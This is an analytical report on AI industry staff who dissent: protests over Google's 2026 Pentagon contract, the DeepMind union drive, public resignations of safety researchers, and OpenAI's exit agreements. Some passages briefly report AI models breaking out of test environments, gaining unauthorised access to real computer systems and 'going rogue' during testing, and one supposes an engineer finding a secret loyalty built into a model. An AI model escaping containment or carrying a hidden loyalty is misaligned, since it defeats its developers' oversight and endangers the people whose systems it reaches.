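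Staff had very little time to oppose Google's 2026 contract, whereas the Maven protesters had three months between the first news story and Google's decision, and the Maven contract still had about nine months to run at that point. Google negotiated the 2026 contract without telling most employees, so open dissent could begin only after the news leaked, when the deal was almost done. The letter kept gathering signatures afterwards and reached about 1,000, but Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military.

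Some staff then left. Turner resigned, and Liguori stopped work the day after the announcement, using up sick leave and holiday until she formally resigned on 20 October. She told Biddle (2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*) that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, had resigned earlier in October. He told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon was using its AI, according to a Chinese summary of its report (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*). Dean had left Google by early August. Turner welcomed this as consistent with a pledge against autonomous weapons that Dean had signed in 2018, but acknowledged that no public information linked his departure to the contract.

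None of this changed the contract, but Liguori won a concession on a different matter. Google's contracts with employees had forbidden them to disparage the company for the rest of their lives. In early November, after she had publicly broken that rule, an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce it against former employees.

### The companies' case and the protesters' reply

Google defends its military work partly as a duty. Hassabis has argued that the world has changed since Google bought DeepMind in 2014, that several companies now offer very capable models, and that American technology companies should help their country defend itself. A Google spokeswoman said in April 2026 that the company was one of many suppliers and still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. The Pentagon says private companies should not dictate how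 it uses their products in wartime or in preparation for war.

Turner replied that Hassabis had offered a false choice, because Google could help democracies compete with China and still insist on limits. He also thought "lawful" was a weak standard. US agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and have an AI system combine it into detailed profiles, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance.

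Hassabis also argues that having trusted people in the room when Google makes decisions is a better restraint than a partly independent board. He once tried to give DeepMind such a board and failed, and he has since come to doubt that one would do the right thing in a crisis. Turner answered that Hassabis had been in the room for this contract and that it contained no binding limits. Turner concedes that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse, but the terms were already close to the worst he had imagined.

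The protesters are more convincing when they doubt that Google can keep its own promises. A company can't guarantee that nobody will use its product for surveillance if it can't see how customers use it and has no right to stop them. Whether a company should have a veto over an elected government is a harder question, and the protesters disagreed about it. The April signatories wanted no classified work at all, while Turner and Kalinowski would have accepted some military uses under clear limits.

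### Why staff have less leverage than in 2018

A far larger share of Google's workforce signed the Maven petition than any of the later letters on military AI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had nearly 200,000 employees by 2025, and the table uses that number for the 2026 petitions.

| Petition | Signatures | Share of staff | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, by May 2018 | 4,000 | 5% | 20 |
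| Amazon, AI plans, November 2025 | 1,000 | 0.07% | 1,500 |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", Google signatories, early 2026 | 800 | 0.4% | 250 |
| Google, classified work, when sent in April 2026 | 600 | 0.3% | 330 |
| Google, classified work, by early May 2026 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 200 |
| Google, protection from layoffs, July 2026 | 4,500 | 2.3% | 44 |

One explanation for the fall is a weaker job market. In 2018 a Google engineer who resigned could expect to find a similar job quickly. Technology companies have since laid off many staff, and a DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that automation was also making internal resistance harder. The last row of the table supports this explanation. TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026) describes a petition with more than four times as many signatures as the one on classified work. People worried about losing their jobs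 may be more willing to sign a letter about layoffs than one that accuses their employer of helping to kill people.

Dismissals have probably discouraged protest too. The Maven organisers ran their campaign openly at company meetings. After Google dismissed about 50 people over Nimbus, its staff knew that a sit-in could get them fired. Signing a letter is much safer, yet a third of the April signatories withheld their names. They feared retaliation, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google says it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

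Google also made it harder for staff to find one another when it closed its internal social network and many mailing lists after Maven. Turner understood that the company disapproved of organising in large internal channels, so in February he posted a message about the Pentagon in a DeepMind discussion channel, noted which of the 125 or more people had reacted with a heart, and privately invited them to sign his petition. Some staff never heard about the April letter. But these restrictions can't explain everything, because 4,500 people still signed the petition on layoffs three months later.

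Rival suppliers weaken the threat to withhold labour. By October 2026 OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX and a start-up called Reflection had signed similar agreements with the Pentagon, so Google's managers could say that refusing would cost the company money without depriving the military of AI. Google had rivals in 2018 too, and Palantir took over much of Maven. But in 2026 OpenAI signed a deal within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, which made the risk of losing work to a rival hard to dismiss as theoretical.

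The government has also shown that it will punish a company that refuses. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, although a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional. Turner had warned senior colleagues that Google was especially exposed to such pressure because it held many government contracts and faced antitrust cases. When Google dropped Maven, it gave up future sales but faced no comparable threat.

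Google also has more to lose now. Maven was worth $15 million over 18 months. In 2022 Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare for 2027. The product has also changed. In 2018 nine engineers could delay a security feature that mattered mainly to government customers. Google now sells the Pentagon the same Gemini models it sells everyone else, so an engineer who wants no part in military work would have to stop improving the company's main AI product.

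Companies now have more to lose by giving in, and that probably matters more than the weakness of the staff. DeepMind's researchers are still hard to replace and many of them opposed the contract, but Google signed it anyway. Microsoft had dismissed protesters and was in the middle of layoffs in 2025, but it still gave way when it could satisfy critics by cutting off a few services to one customer. The evidence is not conclusive, since nobody knows what Google would have done if 5% of its staff had signed in 2026 or if Dean had threatened to leave before the deal.

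### The union drive at DeepMind

Some of DeepMind's staff in London are trying to regain leverage by forming a union. They began after Google withdrew its pledge on weapons in February 2025, according to WIRED reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). They want Google to drop its agreements with the US and Israeli militaries, and they want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds.

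In spring 2026 the Communication Workers Union asked its members at DeepMind whether to seek recognition, the right to bargain on behalf of staff, and 98% said yes (Fortune, 2026). Google objected that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted, which was fair, because union members were bound to favour recognition. In May the company declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

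A union official told WIRED that managers had treated those talks as a box-ticking exercise, while Google said it had acted in good faith. On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and another union, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a formal ballot. About 1,000 staff would be covered, or 1,200 by the organisers' estimate.

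British law has recently become more favourable to them. Since 30 October unions have had a right to enter workplaces to recruit, and employers who keep refusing can be fined up to £500,000. Google agreed within days to admit Prospect, a different union, to its UK offices, as Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*. Prospect has more conventional aims, wanting a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI at work.

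The DeepMind staff were still waiting for their ballot on 1 December, and winning it might not give them a say over military work. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Google's lawyers expect any union to be limited to bargaining over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not which contracts the company signs. If the lawyers are right, staff would have to put pressure on the company in other ways. Liguori thinks a strike would be powerful because AI models need constant maintenance, but she told Steinhorn she was not claiming one was close.

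## Why have AI safety staff resigned in public, and what did they disclose?

Kalinowski, Turner and Liguori resigned over particular military contracts. Safety staff who resign in public usually complain more broadly that their employer or the whole industry is building powerful AI faster than anyone can make it safe. Many of them had tested models or written the safety reports that companies publish at launch, so they knew a lot that outsiders didn't, but they revealed little of it. Of 14 well-known people and groups who left between 2020 and October 2026, one disclosed specific new facts, two described disputes inside the company, nine offered only opinions, and two made no public criticism when they left.

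### The departures from OpenAI up to May 2024

The founders of Anthropic said almost nothing critical of OpenAI when they left. Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's research, resigned at the end of 2020 along with several colleagues, and they started Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic has since presented itself as the more safety-minded of the two companies (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). But when OpenAI announced the departures, it thanked Amodei and said only that the group's project would probably focus less on products and more on research.

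In May 2024 OpenAI lost both leaders of its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, left first. He had initially backed the board when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, so he evidently had serious doubts about how Altman ran the company, but his farewell message gave no hint of them. He expressed confidence that the company would make AGI "both safe and beneficial" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Eight months later, Fortune (2025) noted that Sutskever had still not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety.

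Jan Leike, the team's other leader, was much blunter, writing on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time before reaching a breaking point. He also complained that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, according to the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of its computing power the year before. Altman replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into other research.

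Leike told outsiders about a dispute they could not have seen, and he apparently put valuable shares at risk by doing so. But he gave no figures for the computing power and described no specific decision in which the company had put a product ahead of safety. He ended by urging his remaining colleagues to change the company's culture.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement. In August he told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. These figures, which an outsider would have found very hard to compile, let people check Leike's general complaint against something concrete. Kokotajlo said the departures weren't coordinated and that he thought people were "individually giving up".

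His figures also give a rough idea of how many departures the public never hears about. About 14 people had left within months, and only a few became known for criticising the company.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Four current and two former OpenAI employees withheld their names. The five OpenAI signatories who gave their names, including Kokotajlo, had all already left the company.

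The signatories complained that AI companies had little obligation to share what they knew about risks, and that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from speaking to anyone except the companies they were worried about. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding money or shares that a person has already earned.
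2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

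Only the fourth commitment would protect someone who disclosed a secret to the public, and the signatories intended it as a last resort. They accepted that, once a company had an adequate anonymous channel, staff should use it first and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

The journalist Casey Newton found the accompanying accusations disappointing. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he pointed out that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint to The New York Times, which was that, in the view of some staff, Microsoft had added an inadequately tested new version of GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Newton also thought that people who sign such letters fail to connect their worries to particular products and decisions, and say surprisingly little about what safe development would look like.

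Newton said he sympathised with people who warn about problems that haven't happened yet, and he acknowledged that the agreements the group had signed might explain why its charges felt so thin. But he predicted that the letter would change few minds, because people who already feared AI would see it as proof that insiders shared their fears, and sceptics would see another warning without evidence.

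OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It had already created an anonymous hotline for staff and, after Vox reported on the harsher terms in its agreements, had said it was removing some of them, but none of this met the fourth demand.

### The later leavers of 2024

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on how ready the company and the world were for AGI, resigned in October 2024. He felt the company restricted what he could publish too tightly, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. He wrote that he had told executives and the board a fair amount about what OpenAI needed to do and "what the gaps are", but he did not tell the public what those gaps were. When he complained about companies cutting corners on safety, he took care not to single out OpenAI. Obsolete quoted a commentator who inferred that the executives had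 not been listening, but Brundage did not say so.

OpenAI disbanded Brundage's AGI Readiness team as he left, five months after it had dissolved Superalignment. In June, before Brundage left, Newton had described a pattern in which technology companies hire idealistic people to build safeguards, lose interest in their work, and eliminate the team in a reorganisation once some of them speak out. In February 2026 OpenAI also broke up its seven-person mission alignment group, whose leader said its research was "wrapping up".

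The week Brundage resigned, another former OpenAI researcher, Suchir Balaji, made the more concrete charge that the company had infringed copyright in training its models (Meyer, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, 2024). Few other former employees have accused OpenAI of breaking the law. But publishers were already suing the company over the practice, so Balaji mainly added an insider's opinion that they were right.

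Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left OpenAI in November 2024 and explained why the following January. He called the race to build AGI a "risky gamble". His warning concerned the whole industry, and he disclosed nothing about OpenAI.

Other safety staff left their roles without complaining publicly. In 2025 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stopped running OpenAI's preparedness work, which assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and became an intern on a healthcare team at the same company. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported the change after he described it on LinkedIn as a return to hands-on work. OpenAI said he was excited about his new area and that it had given responsibility for safety governance to a committee. These explanations may be complete, but outsiders could not have told from what he wrote whether he had misgivings.

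### Sharma and Hitzig in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who ran Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, posted a resignation letter on 9 February 2026 and planned to study poetry. He warned that "the world is in peril" from a set of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he didn't give an example or a specific reason for leaving, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) pointed out.

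That week, Anthropic published a safety report that found "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in its newest model, including some support for developing chemical weapons, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. The report was far more specific about what could go wrong with Anthropic's models than the letter by the company's departing head of safeguards research.

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in The New York Times two days after Sharma's letter. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that users had confided in the chatbot on an unprecedented scale, and that a company dependent on advertising would have strong reasons to break its own rules about how it used their trust. OpenAI says it will label advertisements and won't let them influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig was openly dissenting from an announced policy and predicting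 its effects. She did not allege that OpenAI had already broken its promise.

The press tended to group such resignations with friendlier ones. Tech Brew described at least four senior people as "loud quitting" that week, and its account included xAI co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba. Both had posted amicable farewells, and Elon Musk implied that he had pushed them out. Counting everyone who announced a departure can therefore overstate the number of dissenting AI staff.

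### Coxon and the autumn of 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic reached far more people than any before it. Huamani reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On 8 September 2026 he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Revkin, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, 2026). Neither company immediately replied to requests for comment.

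Coxon made one claim that depended on inside knowledge, about what his colleagues believed. He said OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but had persuaded themselves that they must win the race because no rival would behave as responsibly.

Two current Anthropic employees then backed Coxon under their own names. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, identifies this as the main difference from earlier resignations. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly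 on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

Hubinger's remark about the missing plan was perhaps the most useful in the exchange, and he kept his job. All the current OpenAI staff who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 did so anonymously. Two years later, senior Anthropic staff could say publicly, apparently without much fear, that their employer might help cause human extinction.

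This was less defiant than it might seem, because Hubinger and Marks were confirming something that many of their colleagues had already told the public. Anthropic's leaders had long said that AI could be catastrophic, and the company had recently promised to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. Beatrice Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow the automated development of AI.

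Even so, Coxon's posts seem to have affected the debate. *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that public attention to the dangers of AI surged in the following days (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). That weekend Amodei published a 3,800-word essay urging the industry to slow down its work on the most advanced systems, and Altman and Musk supported him. Coxon's posts were not the only cause, since many people were already alarmed by OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

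Two more safety researchers who had left Google DeepMind spoke out soon afterwards. Bilal Chughtai, who had left over the summer, posted on 14 September that AI had the potential to kill everyone. But he also said he was still optimistic that AI could be developed safely and that his next job would focus on this, according to 凤凰网's *又一位研究员发布离职警告 谷歌前员工：AI可能害死所有人* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reported that Josh Engels, from the AGI safety team, warned of "immense harm" within five years.

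Robert O'Callahan, who worked on AI chips at Google, resigned later that month because he did not want to make AI cheaper and faster when it was already advancing too quickly. He told colleagues that he liked them and had enjoyed being well paid to solve interesting problems, but as a Christian he felt unable to ignore what his work would lead to. He also said he had seen no solid evidence for the common suspicion that people were exaggerating the dangers to raise their company's share price or to have regulators shut out competitors, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026), which relays Business Insider's reporting. Google declined to comment.

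### David Robinson's complaint about culture

David Robinson probably knew more about OpenAI's safety testing than most people who had resigned before him. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an Atlantic essay on 3 October 2026, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this approach was becoming too dangerous as its models grew more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

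Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but complained that they were rushing "from one launch to the next" and so could not take enough care, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). He cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing as an example. OpenAI had already announced that incident, so Robinson's account added only a well-placed insider's explanation of it.

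OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The company had just shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that failed OpenAI's safety tests, which is some evidence for that last claim. Robinson could reasonably answer that he would expect even a company that relies on trial and error to catch one bad model before launch.

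The next prominent resignations, Kirsch's and Liguori's from DeepMind, were about military work.

### What the resignations disclosed

The table sorts these departures by what outsiders learned from them. It leaves out Candela, who stayed at OpenAI, and the xAI founders, who raised no safety concerns.

| Who left | When | Main complaint | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues (OpenAI) | 2020–21 | None in public at the time | Nothing |
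| Kokotajlo (OpenAI) | April 2024 | Reckless race to build AGI | New facts: the fall in safety staff, and a second-hand claim about Microsoft |
| Sutskever (OpenAI) | May 2024 | None; he praised the company | Nothing |
| Leike (OpenAI) | May 2024 | Products came before safety | An internal dispute, partly over computing power |
| Balaji (OpenAI) | 2024 | Infringement of copyright | An opinion about a known practice |
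| Brundage (OpenAI) | October 2024 | Limits on what he could publish | An internal dispute, and that unspecified gaps existed |
| Adler (OpenAI) | November 2024 | The race to build AGI | An opinion |
| Sharma (Anthropic) | February 2026 | Difficulty of acting on values | An opinion |
| Hitzig (OpenAI) | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | An opinion about an announced policy |
| Chughtai (Google DeepMind) | Summer 2026 | AI's current path could kill everyone | An opinion |
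| Engels (Google DeepMind) | 2026 | AI could soon do immense harm | An opinion |
| Coxon (Anthropic) | September 2026 | The race to superintelligence | An opinion, and his view of what colleagues believed |
| O'Callahan (Google) | September 2026 | AI is advancing too fast | An opinion |
| Robinson (OpenAI) | October 2026 | A culture without enough care | An opinion about known failures |

Some of these judgements are debatable. Leike's remark about computing power was new, and counting it as a disclosure would raise the total from one to two. Kokotajlo gave his facts to reporters after he had left, so even his resignation did not reveal them. The list also omits anyone who resigned over safety without saying so.

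### Would these people have exposed wrongdoing?

Safety staff who risked large sums of money to warn the public might well do the same to reveal a crime. Coxon left Anthropic when the company was reportedly hoping to sell shares to the public within weeks, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Leike criticised OpenAI when doing so seemed likely to cost him shares he had already earned.

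But almost everyone in the table criticised the company without disclosing confidential information. Most of these statements would have done little to expose executives who had something to hide. Sutskever, for example, had doubted Altman enough to support his dismissal, yet expressed confidence in the company when he left. Brundage and Sharma both indicated that they had seen problems from the inside, but neither described them.

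Restrictive contracts explain some of this reticence, though probably not all of it. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was removing the harshest terms from its agreements, but when Hitzig and Robinson left in 2026, they still spoke mostly about matters that were already public. They presumably had an ordinary duty to protect confidential information, and they may also have wanted to keep friends and find other jobs in the industry.

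Most of them may also have had no hidden wrongdoing to reveal. Hitzig objected to a policy OpenAI had announced, O'Callahan to the whole purpose of his team, and Coxon to a race the companies were running openly. They could explain these objections without revealing secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves announced the most alarming incidents of 2026, in which their models broke out of test environments, so departing staff had less to add.

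The praise for colleagues fits this explanation. Robinson thought decent people were working in a bad system, and O'Callahan liked the people he worked with. Both might have written differently if they had caught someone deliberately corrupting a model.

So far, safety staff seem willing to make large sacrifices to dissent openly, but they usually protect their employer's secrets. It is much harder to say whether they would also conceal a serious crime, since none of them is known to have discovered one and kept quiet. An engineer who found a secret loyalty in a model would have a far stronger reason to break a confidence than a researcher who thinks the company is moving too fast.

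Brundage's way of raising concerns would still be unreliable in such a case. He told the executives and the board about the gaps he had found, and they were the right people to tell if they didn't already know. If the executives had installed the secret loyalty themselves, any response would depend on the board, and the public would learn only that a departing adviser had seen some gaps.

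## What has speaking out cost AI staff, and what protects them?

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares worth millions of dollars. They also had to keep the promise secret. OpenAI has since dropped those terms, and laws in California and the European Union now protect some AI staff who report dangers to the authorities. But California's AI law does not protect people who go to a reporter, and the EU's rules protect them only in some circumstances. Companies also still dismiss people they catch leaking.

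### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

OpenAI attached conditions to its staff's vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. Staff at private technology companies often receive most of their pay as equity, which they earn in stages, and they usually think of the vested part as theirs, like salary already paid.

Vox obtained hundreds of pages of OpenAI's documents and traced these conditions to papers Altman signed in April 2023 that set up a holding company for staff equity. Former employees would lose their vested equity unless they signed a general release, ordinarily a promise not to sue, within 60 days. OpenAI could also cut a dismissed employee's holdings to zero and decide who took part in tender offers, the occasional sales in which a private company's staff can sell their shares for cash.

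When someone resigned, OpenAI sent them a letter repeating the 60-day condition and a release to sign. Besides a promise not to sue, the release forbade the leaver to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their life or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. In return, OpenAI offered only equity the person had already earned. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one leaver asked for two more weeks, a company representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

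Most people signed. One who refused and consulted a lawyer received new papers. These no longer threatened to cancel his equity, but they would have barred him from future tender offers and left him unable to sell his shares, perhaps for years. OpenAI could apply this pressure and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

The ban on mentioning the agreement made its other terms much harder to challenge. Outsiders who noticed that former staff seldom criticised OpenAI could not tell whether those staff were satisfied or contractually barred from criticising it. Recruits could not find out what they would have to sign when they left, and departing staff could not compare terms or plan a joint lawsuit.

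Some staff obeyed OpenAI's threat to their equity, though a lawsuit might well have succeeded. In a reply to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong forum post, a former employee wrote that, according to recent legal advice, the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. The same person had signed it and sold all their OpenAI equity without realising that the company might try to take the equity back or block the sale.

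### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo was the first person publicly known to have refused to sign. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* valued the equity he risked losing at about $2 million. He explained his decision on LessWrong in replies to simeon_c, a user who wanted donors to compensate Kokotajlo. He estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, the family would have had at most about $350,000 left.

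Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say and was a little scared of media attention. Refusing the exit agreement preserved his right to criticise the company openly, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from disclosing its secrets.

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024). She reported that she had seen the agreement, so somebody had leaked it or shown it to her. Kokotajlo's public refusal gave readers a named person who had faced the choice. Altman apologised the next day, saying that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and that he had not known about the provision.

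Piper's second article, on 22 May, made that hard to believe. The terms that threatened equity had been in place since 2019, and Altman's signature appeared three times in the holding company's papers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that Altman had signed without reading every clause, as executives sometimes do with long documents, because a clause threatening vested equity was so unusual that lawyers would hardly have added it without asking. In *OpenAI Fallout*, Mowshowitz (2024) also pointed out that OpenAI was still using such language on 29 April.

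OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it promised not to cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also released most of them from the ban on criticising the company, except those it had promised not to criticise in return, and removed the ban from its standard exit papers. Ordinary confidentiality duties remained.

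Mowshowitz thought this left former staff exposed. He doubted that the message was legally binding and noted that OpenAI had not given up its control over tender offers. A company spokesperson told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. The spokesperson did not rule out excluding someone from a sale for criticizing the company.

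The number of people who gained the freedom to speak is unclear. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit, cites a LessWrong post's estimate that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. Others may have received the same message and seen no reason to announce it.

OpenAI backed down within a week of the first article. One person's refusal and a set of leaked documents were enough, without a petition. The concession was easy in one respect, because the company gave up no contract or product and few people would have defended the old terms in public. Yet for five years, nobody who signed those terms had exposed them.

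### The complaint to the securities regulator

OpenAI's retreat left open whether the agreements had been legal. In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC regulates US investment markets, and its rules forbid companies to hinder people from reporting suspected violations to it. The whistleblowers' lawyer then wrote to the SEC's chairman on 1 July. Senator Chuck Grassley's office received the letter from whistleblowers and gave a copy to reporters, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

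The complainants' law firm described four alleged violations in a press release, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

- The ban on criticism made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
- Staff needed OpenAI's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
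- Staff had to keep the agreements confidential even where the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- Staff had to give up the payments that Congress created to encourage and support whistleblowers.

The requirement for consent was arguably worse than the lifetime ban on criticism, because an employee who suspected the company of breaking the law would have needed its permission to report it. The complainants wanted the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's non-disclosure contracts, fine the company for every improper one, and make it tell past and present staff about their right to report. According to Transformer, OpenAI insisted that its policy was never meant to stop people reporting to regulators.

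Grassley (2024) tried to measure the effect by asking Altman, in a letter that August, how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and how often OpenAI had granted it.

The complaint's outcome is unknown. The lawyer said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). The SEC would not say whether a complaint existed, although it has penalised other companies for similar contracts (Law360, *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*).

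### What Anthropic said about its own agreements

Anthropic had used secret non-disparagement agreements too, though with much less money at stake. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged on LessWrong in mid-2024 that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June.

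McCandlish also said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". A critic who had seen some of them replied that they clearly forbade people to mention the terms. McCandlish then clarified that signatories could now discuss the agreements even if a contract had previously prevented it. He said Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns, but would continue to honour mutual agreements.

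Someone who turns down a severance agreement normally gives up a few weeks' or months' extra pay, whereas Kokotajlo expected to lose most of what his family owned. But in both cases, secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing who is free to criticise the company.

### Dismissals and leak investigations

Employees who speak out without resigning can lose their jobs, as about 50 people did at Google after the Nimbus sit-ins. Google's best-known dispute with individual researchers began over an academic paper.

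Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led an AI ethics team at Google. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to AIWI, Gebru had her manager's approval before executives blocked publication. She set conditions for staying, and in December Google told her it was accepting her resignation. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had ignored too much relevant research.

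Mitchell then searched her work messages, reportedly with an automated script, for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The company locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company.

Gebru had not disclosed any secrets, since the paper was about risks of a technology that many outsiders were also studying. Her case suggests that even a prominent researcher can suffer for dissenting openly. Mitchell's case is harder to judge because a company has good reason to forbid staff to copy confidential files, but an employee who wants to prove mistreatment may have no other evidence.

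OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a document about safety preparations with three outside researchers for feedback, after checking it for anything sensitive. The company had objected to a passage about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

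Aschenbrenner also believed he was being punished for an earlier complaint. He had written a memo criticising OpenAI's protections against foreign spies and, after a security incident, shared it with board members. He said the company told him the memo was one reason it fired him instead of warning him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure. Outsiders have seen neither document, so they can't tell whether he was careless with confidential information or OpenAI used a minor breach to remove a critic.

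Meta has investigated leaks on a larger scale. In February 2025 it told The Verge that it had dismissed roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to dismiss more. Its rule applied "no matter the intent", so an employee who leaked confidential evidence of wrongdoing would also have broken it.

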